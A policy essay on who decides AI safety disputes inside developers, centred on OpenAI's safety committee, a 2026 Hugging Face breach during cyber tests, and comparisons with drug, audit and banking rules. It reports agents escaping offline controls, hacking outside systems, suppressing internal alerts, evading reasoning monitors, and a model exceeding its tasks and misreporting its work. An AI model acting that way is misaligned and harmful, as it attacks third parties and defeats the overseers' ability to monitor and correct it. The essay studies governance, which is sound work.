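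The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27, keeps the safety committee in the non-profit. The committee's chair must be a director of the non-profit but not of the company that sells the models. The chair may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

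The other members have less separation from the company. The memorandum doesn't bar them from the company's board, and it doesn't expressly keep the chief executive off the committee. It also doesn't specify who appoints, pays or removes the members, though presumably the non-profit's board does. Only one other director had to be off the company's board within a year. The rest may serve on both boards if they take annual training on their duties to each.

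### The power to halt a release

The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, and can go as far as stopping a model's release, even if the model is below the company's own danger threshold. Delaware obtained the same commitment.

To stop the release in the opening dispute, safety staff at most developers would have to show that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold. OpenAI's committee could stop it even if it agreed with the head of product that the model had not crossed the threshold. This power removes much of the advantage executives gain from helping to write the thresholds. The committee could also choose a milder measure, such as limiting who may use the model.

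The company and the non-profit must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum doesn't define this right, except as consistent with OpenAI's earlier practice. The attorney general gets a copy of the contract, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish it.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. It oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and training and testing are part of development, so one could argue that the approval right covers them. But the sentence about halting mentions only release, and a research director who wanted to continue a test could cite that wording.

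### Directors who may consider only the mission

On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. If delaying a model's release by six weeks would cost the company $200 million, a director can't lawfully count that loss as a reason to release the model now.

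But a director can still find reasons to support a risky release. OpenAI has argued that distributing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A director who believes this can support the release for the sake of the mission, and an outsider would struggle to show that he was really motivated by revenue. The rule covers directors, but executives choose which tests to run and prepare much of what the directors read.

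### What the states can do about a breach

California's memorandum works much like a contract. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. If executives released a model that the committee had halted, Bonta could presumably ask the court to order them to withdraw it, but millions of people might have used it by the time a judge ruled. The memorandum sets no fine and doesn't make the model illegal to sell.

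The non-profit could act faster, because it can remove the company's directors. It could probably also enforce the contract that gives the committee its approval right. But some of the people voting on these steps may also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI promised that the safety committee would keep its power to halt releases. The company must also tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, which suggests that it can change the committee's other powers after giving notice. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the non-profit's mission and strategy committee twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require similar meetings with the safety committee.

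Jennings made her statement of no objection conditional on OpenAI's commitments to her. Her announcement lists no penalty for breaking them, although she keeps her general authority over Delaware charities.

### Who let the tests continue

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models, acting as agents that carry out tasks on their own, got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

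OpenAI staff had at least two chances to stop the tests before the attack. On June 27, two weeks before it, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to one of the tests. OpenAI wrote in its August report on the incident that the on-call response staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an internal system had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the system offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told its maker about the flaw. The cyber tests resumed on July 7. In its account of the restart, OpenAI doesn't name who approved it.

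The staff on call in June had some excuse, since a test of hacking ability is bound to produce suspicious activity. But whoever was on duty had to decide whether to continue a test that might endanger other companies. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

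OpenAI's chronology of the incident doesn't mention the safety committee. It lists technical events, so it might leave out a briefing, but nothing in it suggests that anyone asked the committee whether to continue the tests. OpenAI noticed the activity on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and its incident responders began stopping the tests that day.

On July 21 OpenAI announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It also said that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and how much they slowed research. These statements establish that executives kept the committee informed, but not that the committee ordered or refused anything.

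Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models had already reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework. The company's rules require stronger safeguards before it can continue developing a model at that level. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it. OpenAI's spokesperson did not answer the specific question and pointed to the review and the committee's oversight. In September OpenAI called a later model the first it had designated Critical, so it had not put the research prototype in that category.

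### A veto over release and a model nobody planned to release

The committee's power to halt a release was of little use against the July attack, because nobody was proposing to release the research prototype. The broader approval right may have covered the tests, but four directors can't approve every test or object to one they haven't heard about. Kolter was entitled to the information the company's directors received, but they were unlikely to receive a warning whose importance the incident managers had missed.

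A veto over release suits products that cause harm only after they are sold. A contaminated batch of tablets hurts nobody while it sits in a warehouse, so a drug maker's quality unit can wait for laboratory results before deciding whether to release it. But an AI agent can damage another company's systems while its developer is still testing it, before a veto over release would apply.

OpenAI promised in its August report to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that the staff involved had not been sure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new procedure that sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within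 30 minutes that the alert was false. The procedure applies to all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, and covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and tests that involve tools.

In June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, uncertainty should lead to a pause. This helps the safety staff, but Help Net Security's account doesn't specify who decides if the research team calls an alert false and the safety team disagrees. The procedure also depends on alerts reaching staff, and in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

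### Who paused the training

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that test results and expert assessments "led us to conclude" this, but does not identify the person or group that decided. The safety framework seems to have mattered, because AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company's rules required stronger safeguards before development could resume.

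OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Altman publicly described the slowdown as something the company had always promised to do if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, but this doesn't establish that he made the decision. The company restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which gives the date, doesn't mention the safety committee or name anyone who approved the restart.

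In September OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, after its agents probed government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* attributes the decision only to the company.

The pauses show that OpenAI can stop expensive research for safety reasons. They are weaker evidence that its safety staff have authority, because each followed an embarrassing incident or a threshold the company had publicly committed to, so executives may have needed little persuading.

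### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on September 3. Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, was among the officials who presented the findings to reporters, according to Politis' *OpenAI's New Astra Model Triggers Tougher Safety Measures*. Neither the September 1 post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, mentions the committee. The committee may well have reviewed the decision and agreed, given its approval right.

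The test results left room for disagreement. In simulations designed to tempt models into attacking the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attempted an attack 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But Astra was also better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehavior, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. A cautious safety researcher might have asked for more time to find out whether this ability made Astra's result in the attack tests less trustworthy. OpenAI published both results but not any internal argument about them.

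At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and telling users what it had done. Her statement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, doesn't identify who made the final decision.

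This is the closest public case to the opening dispute, and the outcome was the cautious one, though it is unclear whether anyone disagreed. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the head of product may have wanted to hold it back too. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where, as ITPro notes, most of the company's incidents had occurred.

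The committee's judgment on such questions depends on the staff who assess the models. OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article gives a reasonable argument for the change, which is that a central team may know the models less well and its warnings may not be acted on. But under the three lines model, the change moves monitoring closer to the people who own the risk. If the assessors' managers also want to finish the model, the committee may hear a milder version of the assessors' concerns.

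### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose committee oversees the company's safety practices.

The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. These opening allegations are against OpenAI as a whole and don't single out an officer or the committee. A trial might reveal which policies staff broke and who knew about it.

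The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. The state says OpenAI claimed to have learned of it from Hugging Face. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring detected suspicious activity and that it then contacted Hugging Face, which had already publicly disclosed a breach. If OpenAI's version is right, its monitoring detected the attack several days late.

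OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta brought one claim under California's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements to the public, and another for public nuisance. He did not bring a separate claim for breach of the 2025 memorandum, in which OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. Yet he had to use a subpoena to investigate the attack, and he alleges that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the memorandum did not get the state the information it wanted about the attack.

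OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He has a point about the rest of the industry. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI over similar incidents, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But his point doesn't address the state's allegations about OpenAI's own oversight, and no court had ruled on those as of IBTimes UK's report.

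The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works. Such an order could set conditions for training and internal testing, which the 2025 agreements mention only under the committee's general oversight of development.

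## Whether AI mandates would settle disputes as the earlier ones did

The case for giving AI developers formal risk functions often draws on other industries. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, write that developers' safety frameworks often lack the rigor of other high-risk industries, and they adapt established risk management to close the gap. A law that named such functions would settle disputes inside AI developers if three premises held:

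1. Earlier mandates settled disputes inside firms.
2. We can identify the features that did the settling.
3. The AI rules have those features.

The first premise is largely true for drug makers, partly true for audit committees and mostly false for banks. The second is plausible but hard to prove from three industries. The third is false for most of the AI rules now in force.

### Whether the older mandates settled anything

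Researchers have measured fraud, bad loans and share prices at firms with and without the required functions. These are only indirect measures of whether the earlier mandates settled disputes, because a bank can settle every internal dispute promptly and still choose to take a lot of risk. To judge whether the mandates settled disputes, we have to rely on interviews, inspections and the wording of the rules.

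Quality units probably end most disputes over drug batches, especially those that can be decided by a clear number. Audit committees gained the legal power to choose the auditor, but executives still steer many of those choices and settle most accounting disputes with the auditor before the directors hear about them.

Banking rules never gave the chief risk officer a veto, so the failure of Silicon Valley Bank is poor evidence against one. The bank had a weaker arrangement, in which an officer reports a danger and hopes that directors act. Most of the AI rules resemble that arrangement, so banking is the more relevant but less encouraging precedent.

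### Which features did the work

The drug rules combine a veto, a limit fixed before testing, control over repeat tests and a ban on selling what the unit rejects. The bank rules lack the veto and the ban, and bank managers have more influence over the measurements. Because we are comparing only a few industries that differ in many ways, we can't tell from the comparison alone which difference matters most.

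Comparisons within the drug industry help more, because the unit's legal power is the same in every case. The veto works better when the unit can apply a numerical limit than when it must judge a doubtful explanation, such as the theory that insects had got into sealed test plates. It also worked badly at Barr Laboratories, where staff could repeat a test until a batch passed. A veto seems to need a clear standard and some protection for the evidence.

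Audit committees show that control over appointments is also insufficient by itself, because the directors still depend on executives who know the accounts better.

The cost of a refusal probably matters too, although it is not in any of these rules. If the 400,000 blood-pressure tablets sell for 10 cents each, rejecting the batch costs the company $40,000 in sales, and it will make another batch next week. A six-week delay to an AI model could cost even the smallest developer covered by California's SB 53 more than $1 million, and the largest developers far more, so the safety officer's refusal would go straight to the chief executive.

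Quality units face similar pressure when a problem affects a whole production line. K.C. Pharmaceuticals kept releasing sterile products after its filling process failed three tests. Acting on those results might have meant stopping production. One company can't establish a pattern, but the case suggests that a quality unit's veto may work less well for a product on which the firm's annual results depend than for routine batches.

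### The rules side by side

The table compares each set of rules on the same five questions. It leaves out China's ethics committees, which can refuse a research project but might never see a dispute over releasing a finished model.

| Rules | Whom they name | What that person or body may decide | Who appoints, pays and removes them | Standard | If executives ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
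| US drug rules | Quality control unit | Approve or reject batches, procedures and specifications | Left to the company | Written specification, fixed before testing | The drug is illegal to sell |
| EU drug rules | Qualified Person | Certify each batch before sale | The company, which must report an unexpected replacement | The law and the drug's marketing authorization | The company may not sell the batch |
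| Sarbanes-Oxley | Audit committee of independent directors | Choose, pay and oversee the auditor; resolve accounting disagreements | Left to the company, but members may not take consulting fees | Accounting rules | The exchange can delist the shares |
| US bank rules (Regulation YY) | Board risk committee and chief risk officer | The committee approves risk policies; the officer monitors limits and reports | Not specified for the officer | Limits that the board and managers set | Supervisors can demand changes, but the product stays legal |
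| EU code for AI | Risk owners, a monitoring executive, an oversight body and an assurance provider, as suits the company | No stated power to block a release | Not specified | The company's own criteria | The company may have to show that it complies in another way; fines depend on a breach of the AI Act |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | Nobody with power over a release | Whatever the company's framework provides | Left to the company | The company's own framework | Civil penalties, if the company broke its framework |
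| OpenAI's agreements | Safety committee of the non-profit | Halt a release, even below the danger threshold | Not specified; presumably the non-profit's board | OpenAI's mission and the members' judgment | California can go to court |

None of the AI rules has every feature of the drug rules. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but no regulator set the standard it applies, and a model released over its objection would not automatically be illegal. The EU code separates the monitoring executive from research and product development, a separation that section 211.22 does not require for a drug maker's quality unit. However, the code does not give the executive a veto like the quality unit's.

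### The opening dispute under six sets of rules

Suppose the developer's framework bars releasing any model that breaks into a typical company's network in more than 25 percent of attempts. The new model succeeded in 12 of 40, or 30 percent. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 18 and 45 percent. The safety staff want six more weeks of testing. The head of product thinks the target was too easy, points out that customers will face filters, and wants to launch before a competitor does.

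Under a rule like the drug makers', the safety unit would decide. The model failed the test that the company had agreed to use, so the unit would not have to prove that the true rate was above 25 percent. The head of product could ask for an investigation into whether the target was too easy, much as a production manager can ask whether the laboratory made a mistake. But he couldn't discard the result just because a second run came out at 22 percent. He could also propose stronger filters, but these, like reprocessing a batch, would need the unit's approval. If he and the chief executive released the model anyway, they would break the law even if it never harmed anyone.

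Under a rule like Sarbanes-Oxley, a committee of independent directors would choose an outside evaluator, set its fee and receive its report. The committee would have to resolve any disagreement between the evaluator and the head of product about the 30 percent figure. Its decision would settle what the company told the public about the risk, but the executives could still release the model unless the law also required a favorable report. In practice, the evaluator and the head of product might agree on two weeks of extra testing before any director heard that the safety staff had asked for six.

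Under a rule like Regulation YY, the chief executive and other senior managers would decide whether to launch. A chief risk officer could take her objection to the board's risk committee, but the managers would not have to wait for the directors, so the result would depend heavily on whether the committee met before launch day.

Under the EU code, the company's own rules would determine whether the monitoring executive, the head of product, the chief executive or a board committee decides a dispute. Executives who overruled the monitoring executive would need an explanation they were willing to give the AI Office.

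Under SB 53, the framework would again determine who decides whether to release the model. If it requires the safety officer's approval, she can cite the law when she refuses. If it only says that senior leaders will consider the test results, the head of product can probably persuade the chief executive to release the model that afternoon. Even then, the 25 percent limit may help the safety staff, because releasing a model that failed it could violate the framework.

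Under OpenAI's agreements, the safety committee could halt the release whether the model's true success rate was above or below the limit. But the safety staff would have to get their evidence to the committee's members in time, without executives toning it down.

### Thresholds that the developer writes

A drug maker's production manager and quality unit understand a specification in much the same way, but people may disagree about what an AI developer's danger threshold means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers use thresholds in different ways. Meta treated them as tripwires for decisions such as stopping development or withholding a model. Anthropic and OpenAI used them to trigger stronger safeguards, after which work could continue. A model that crossed the same threshold might therefore be withheld at one company and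 sold with extra filters at another.

Frameworks also often omit the safety margins that regulators ask for. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable in aviation, while AI developers make that judgment themselves.

Combining several risks is harder still. Suppose the model fails its hacking test but also helps companies find and fix flaws in their own software. Some established methods let a firm accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much, and the head of product would want to release the model on that basis. The safety staff would answer that one failed test should be enough to block the release. Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear which approach developers should take, so a law that gave the safety unit a veto would leave that choice to the unit.

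The best reply is that standards often follow mandates. The securities laws of the 1930s required US companies to produce audited accounts, and accountants wrote much of their formal rulebook afterward. Sarbanes-Oxley required audits of internal controls in 2002, but the new audit regulator didn't issue a standard for them until 2004 and replaced it in 2007. In *Barr*, a court set limits on retesting drugs fifteen years after the FDA gave drug makers' quality units their modern powers. Banks also developed many of their risk models after regulators began to require risk measurements.

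A scientifically imperfect standard can also end an argument. A law could require the safety unit to approve the target, the number of attempts and the passing score before anyone runs the test. If the head of product thought the target was too easy, he would then have to object before he knew the result. The unit could choose a harder target if he had a good case, but his objection would carry less weight if he waited until the model failed.

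This reply has limits. Auditors learned from thousands of companies and frequent errors, whereas only a few developers train the most advanced models, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. The strongest party may also shape the standard, as the most profitable division did at the bank Mikes called Fraser. That settled the dispute there, but probably in favor of the people taking the risk.

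### Danger before the release decision

OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed that an AI model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. Employees may also use a powerful model for months before customers can. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, outside checks on AI developers largely miss the risks of using models internally before release. A safety officer who can veto only the release would also miss these risks.

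The older rules are broader than this objection implies. A drug maker's quality unit approves manufacturing procedures before production starts and reviews the records afterward. A bank's chief risk officer monitors trading limits every day, and China's ethics committees can suspend research already under way. An AI law could likewise require the safety unit's approval before a developer starts a large training run, gives employees access to a new model, runs a test with reduced safeguards, or restarts a system after an incident.

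More approvals would take more people and more computing power. A large bank's risk committee must meet at least quarterly. The internal audit paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an AI developer's committee on that schedule would meet only about once per release. It could set the conditions for training and testing, but staff on duty would have to apply them. During OpenAI's July tests, the important power would have been an engineer's authority to stop a test at two in the morning without first finding a director.

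A power to pause training runs would cause its own disputes, because many alarms are false and a pause wastes expensive computing time. The law could make the pause automatic and give the safety unit control of the restart. The research director could then argue for restarting while the system was off, which would protect outsiders better than arguing while it was running.

### When firms write plans and ignore them

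SB 53 and the EU code require firms to plan how to manage risk, an approach governments had long used for food safety, chemical accidents and pollution. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes such planning rules from rules that require a particular technology or a particular result. Requiring a technology works best when firms are similar and change slowly. Requiring a result works best when the government can measure it cheaply. Planning rules make the most sense when neither condition holds, as in food processing, where factories differ greatly and inspectors can't see bacteria.

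AI development fits that description. Models change quickly, and a regulator can't wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them. But Coglianese and Lazer explain why a firm may write a good plan and then ignore it. In their model, a firm first pays for planning and then learns *M*, the net amount it will gain or lose by carrying out the plan. If it doesn't follow the plan, it faces an expected penalty, *P₂*. Since it has already paid for the planning, it will follow the plan only if *M* is greater than −*P₂*.

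Suppose that waiting six weeks would cost the developer $10 million in profit and prevent $2 million in expected damage to its reputation, so *M* is −$8 million. The developer could face a $1 million penalty under SB 53 for breaking its framework. If the chance of being penalized is one in two, *P₂* is $500,000, and the developer does better financially by releasing the model without waiting. The penalty would have to be more than sixteen times as large to change the decision.

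A safety officer with a veto could change the outcome even if the penalty stayed the same, because she might not share in the $10 million. But the law would still have to stop the head of product from bypassing her. The drug rules do this by making the product illegal to sell if the firm ignores its quality unit, so the firm stands to lose far more than one batch is worth.

Strict enforcement can also discourage firms from looking for danger. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10 percent chance that studying a problem will save it $1 million. Before the cost of the study, that chance is worth $100,000. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a $2 million fix that the government will force the firm to make, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to do it. An AI developer that must obey its safety staff's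 findings has a similar reason to give them less computing time for tests, so a law that gives those staff a veto also has to require the tests.

Early food safety planning rules had mixed results. Three years after the FDA required fish processors to write and follow safety plans, most still had plans that broke the rule. Inspectors came about once a year, and on about half of the visits the product line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could check only its paperwork. Meat and poultry plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but the inspectors often lacked the expertise to judge the plans. A Massachusetts law that required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans, worked better. About 80 percent of the factories in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many saved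 money.

Later studies were more favorable. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites research that linked planning laws to lower toxic air pollution and food safety plans to fewer illnesses. Regulators could eventually measure the pollution and count the illnesses, but they have no comparable way to assess the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Unlike food inspectors, AI regulators have only a handful of major developers to watch, so they could examine each framework closely if they hired people who understood it.

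### Officers for show

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec was more pessimistic about rules that reward companies for their internal arrangements. US courts and regulators often reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that there was little evidence such programs prevented misconduct. Firms could easily copy the outward signs of a good program, and outsiders struggled to tell real programs from imitations, especially after something had gone wrong.

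She expected that companies that profited from breaking the law would buy codes and training courses to protect themselves, so the law would deter them less. She also expected that honest companies would have to buy them too, because they would look negligent otherwise.

Parts of the new AI rules are open to this criticism because they give developers legal benefits whether or not the monitoring executive has ever changed a decision. A developer that adopts the EU code's suggested division of responsibility, which it can do with an organization chart, is presumed to have complied with that part of the code. Under California's SB 813, a voluntary audit can help a developer defend itself in court.

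Krawiec's evidence concerned conduct codes and compliance programs, which are easier to fake than a working veto, and she did not claim that most managers were insincere or that every cooperative form of regulation would fail. If a safety unit rejects a model and the company sells it anyway, a court can read the record of the rejection. But a company can still appoint a safety officer who never rejects anything, and that officer's approvals will look the same as those of an officer whose models were all safe.

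Regulators could look for signs that are harder to copy, such as how often the officer had delayed a release, whether she got the computing time she requested, and what happened to her predecessor. Few refusals would prove little by themselves, since good engineers may fix problems before she has to object. If she requested 10,000 hours of computing time in a year and received 400, that would be much harder to explain.

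### The recent debate about AI developers

Much of the recent work in favor of these functions advises companies rather than calling for a law. The internal audit paper, by Francesca Gomez and colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI governance program, is meant to help developers decide whether and how to set up an audit function. It favors auditing decision rights, safety committees and the controls on overriding them, as well as models. These organizational audits cost less than technical tests of a model and stay valid for longer, because a company changes its committees less often than its models. They would also come closest to showing who wins the opening dispute.

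The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, published *Why Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Need to Include Risk Governance* in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it. SaferAI, the organization behind Campos and colleagues' framework, has gone further by grading developers. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a company marks for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources and for having a committee that advises management on risk. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, received 25 percent on the first item, because its framework described several similar roles, and zero on the second.

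Grades may persuade a company to create a post before a law requires one, but they are open to Krawiec's objection, because a grader who works from published frameworks can more easily see that a post exists than how much authority it carries. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It argues that outsiders often can't tell whether developers follow their own frameworks, and recommends that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. A reviewer could find that a company had bypassed its safety officer only if the framework gave that officer a role.

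The opposing arguments mostly concern detailed rules in general. Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed requirements, and they want regulators to require companies to manage their own risks. Their position allows for a required safety officer but weighs against copying the drug rules in full. They add that without audits, companies may "go through the motions." The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* likewise proposes letting developers design their own practices and having the government check the results. In banking, the OCC now considers its own standards for risk departments too prescriptive for all but the largest banks.

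The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the need for outside checks. They differ over whether a legislature knows enough to choose the internal arrangement that outsiders will check. The evidence from banks supports caution about requiring firms to appoint an officer with a particular title, but we can learn much less from it about requiring a veto, because banking rules never required one.

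### Whose expertise the law would protect

A law that gives safety staff a permanent place in the company has to specify, at least roughly, which staff qualify. Some AI safety specialists test whether models can help with weapons or hacking. Others study whether a model might deceive the people who control it, and others work on discrimination or manipulation. If the law let a unit that measures hacking ability stop releases, that unit's methods could become the usual way to define safety. People with other concerns would have to persuade the unit before they could persuade the company.

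This happened to some extent with earlier specialists. Equal opportunity officers helped define what counted as obeying discrimination law, and bank risk officers often preferred the risks that their models could measure. A legislature could reduce the danger by describing the unit's powers in detail but its methods loosely, or by requiring several kinds of expertise, as China does for its ethics committees. But if the expertise is too varied, the unit's members might not agree on what is dangerous and might leave the decision to the chief executive.

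Other employees may also become less careful, as Pernell and colleagues suspected of bank traders. An engineer who notices a strange result might assume that the safety unit will catch it. To prevent this, a law could give the safety unit a veto but keep research and product executives responsible for the risk, as the EU code suggests. The head of product would then have a reason to find problems before the safety unit does, because a veto would also count as his failure.

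Without a mandate, a safety team depends on the chief executive's support and can lose its staff, computing time or independence in an ordinary reorganization. When OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, for example, the safety staff had no legal right to prevent it.

A legislature that doubts it can design a safety unit could start with a narrower protection. EU drug makers must tell the authorities promptly if they replace a Qualified Person unexpectedly. If AI developers had to report the unexpected replacement of their head of safety, they could still choose their own structure and dismiss whoever held the post. But a regulator would know to ask why if the dismissal came days after that person refused to approve a model.
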